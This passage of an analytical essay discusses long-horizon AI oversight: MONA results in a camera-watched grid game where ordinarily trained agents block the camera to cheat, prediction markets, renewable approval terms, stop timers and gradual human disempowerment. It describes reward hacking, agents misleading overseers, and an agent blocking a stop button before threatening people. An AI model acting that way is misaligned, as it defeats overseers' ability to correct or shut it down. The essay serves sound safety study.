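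- In a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the grid game from the team's published data. A neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

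Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. With the best version, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These results may be weak evidence about MONA, because Heath trained these agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and agents that fail at nearly everything have little chance to cheat.

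MONA makes the agent depend on its overseer's foresight, which is a problem when the overseer is a short-sighted judge. If she cannot see past fifty years, or discounts at 3%, she will approve the policy with the late harm. The grid game shows a related trade-off. When the researchers made the overseer's predictions less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and longer horizons made cheating more likely. Even with very poor predictions, they found a horizon at which the agent did well without cheating.

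MONA also rules out good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which baffled experts until it proved brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks were still limited.

It also doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step. The agent can still try to mislead the overseer about its current action, so each step has to be small enough for her to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage. Signing away a government's power to shut the agent down might take only one step. Cheating can also return if the overseer bases her approval on what happens afterwards, as it did in the loan task when the approval came from running the decision through to the end.

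### Paying for longer forecasts

An overseer with poor foresight could pay others for forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the approval could come from a prediction market or a research team. But traders would predict whatever the market pays them to predict. In the loan task, they might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone that the model was cheating.

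A long-range market also has trouble attracting money. Suppose a contract pays £1 in 200 years if an agent has caused a disaster by then. A trader who can earn 3% a year elsewhere should pay no more than about a quarter of a penny for it, even if she is certain the disaster will happen. The organisers can solve this by investing the stakes and adding the returns to the winnings.

They could also run a chain of shorter markets, each paying out after ten years according to the price in the next, so that nobody would have to live for 200 years to collect. But a trader would then profit by guessing what other traders will believe in ten years, much as the buyer of a freehold needs to think only about the next buyer. If every generation of traders shared the same mistake, trading on it would stay profitable until the disaster came.

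### Fixed terms

The judge could approve the agent for ten years and then reassess it, rather than decide about a million years at once. Safety engineers already reason this way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that a regulator who certifies a new type of aircraft cannot have enough evidence for its whole service life. The regulator needs confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. A clean record over that period then supports confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet.

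In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose such a method for self-driving cars, in which safe operation on a small scale justifies operating on a larger scale. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the general idea as limiting safety claims to a finite "confidence horizon", which moves forward as evidence comes in.

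Short terms can still add up to a long one. Suppose an agent has a clean record of 80 years, and the judge makes each new term 5% as long as the record so far, so that the first lasts four years. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, each term has about a 95% chance of passing without failure. Reaching a million years would take about 193 terms, and the chance that all of them pass without failure is still 0.008%. No single renewal looks reckless, and each board can truthfully say that the record is better than at the last renewal.

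Renewable terms work well if the agent's first failure would be small and visible, because a later board can refuse to renew. They do much less against an agent whose first failure is to seize power. They also do little to shorten the planning horizon of an agent that expects to keep its job. With a 90% chance of renewal every ten years, it can expect to serve for about a century.

Holtman suggests enforcing a term with a timer that stops the agent after a set number of steps, in case its human overseers can no longer stop it. The agent would plan as if the timer and the stop button did not work, so it would have no direct reason to interfere with them. But if it decided to get what it wanted by threatening people, it might first block the stop button, because people who could press it would be harder to threaten. Holtman concludes that no single device can remove all the risk and that designers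 should combine several.

### Power that people can take back

If people are sure to cancel the policy with the late harm in year 200, it is worth 33 at a 3% discount rate and 181 at 0.1%. The impatient judge and the patient one should then both approve it, and they no longer have to agree about the distant future.

They would still disagree about how certain the cancellation has to be. At 0.1%, the harm is worth -8,187, so the patient judge should refuse unless she is at least 97.8% sure that people will be able to stop the policy. At 3%, the impatient judge should approve even if she knows they won't be able to stop it.

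The two judges also differ in how much they would give up to keep the ability to manage without the agent. Suppose people stay in practice by running everything without it for one month a year, and so lose a twelfth of the benefit. The patient judge gives up about 15 units, which is worthwhile if the practice raises the chance of a successful cancellation by just 0.2 percentage points. The impatient judge would give up nearly 3 units to avoid a harm she values at 0.8, so she would never agree. An institution that reasons as she does will let this ability decay.

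*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that short-sighted institutions, which respond to visible crises and neglect slow dangers, would gradually hand their decisions to AI. In a crisis, human deliberation seems too slow, so officials delegate more to AI. The people who could have made those decisions lose their skills or leave, which makes it reasonable to delegate still more. Eventually people keep their votes and titles but can no longer challenge what the AI recommends, though nobody intended this and the AI need not be hostile.

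In Sahoo's model, human capacity falls by 8% a year when institutions delegate every decision, and by another 9% when the capacity goes unused. The loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. Common remedies, such as a formal process for challenging AI decisions, only delay this point to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo therefore proposes deliberately slow and wasteful measures: protecting the budgets of institutions that work on prevention, reserving some major decisions for people, and limiting how far economic power can buy political influence.

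The mechanism is plausible, but the dates are unreliable. Capacity can only fall in the model because its equation has no term for rebuilding capacity, so it isn't surprising that every scenario ends the same way. Sahoo's historical evidence is also weak. The paper reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% to 52% of the federal budget. The two sets of figures can't both be right, because $150 billion was only about a twentieth of the budget in 2007.

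Keeping an agent's power reversible has a drawback even when it works, because if good people can stop the agent, bad people can too. People might want an agent to enforce a treaty or guard a dangerous technology because no later government could switch it off.

### The next few decades

Some people who worry about AI think questions about the far future are a distraction. The online essay *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* argues that most people hardly care what might happen even twenty years from now, so arguments for caution should focus on the near term. Its author suspects that much of the doubt about the danger of AI is really doubt that powerful AI will arrive soon. People who expect it after their lifetimes see little reason to discuss it.

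That is advice about persuasion, but there is a stronger objection along the same lines. If the dangerous period is the next few decades, an agent that gets through it safely may stay safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left by the year 500,000. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% over the first thirty years and one in a million a year after that. The following thousand years add only about 0.1%. A judge would then be right to concentrate on the first thirty years, unless she cared about a period long enough for the tiny yearly risk to build up.

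A decision that cannot be undone may fall within the decades a short-sighted judge can foresee, even if its consequences come much later. If people permanently give up the means of stopping the agent in year 20, they won't be able to stop it in year 200. To catch this, the judge has to ask whether people could still take back each new power the agent gets, and what would make them unable to, but she doesn't have to predict what will happen in year 200.

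So the objection is largely right about where the judge should look. But it doesn't tell her how much to value what she finds there, because the value of being able to stop the agent in year 200 depends on how much she cares about the years after that.

Public indifference may also be less fixed than the essay suggests. A reader replied that people ignore events twenty years away because they don't see how their choices affect them. If so, people may care more about the date when a power becomes permanent than about a harm two centuries away, because they could still affect that date.
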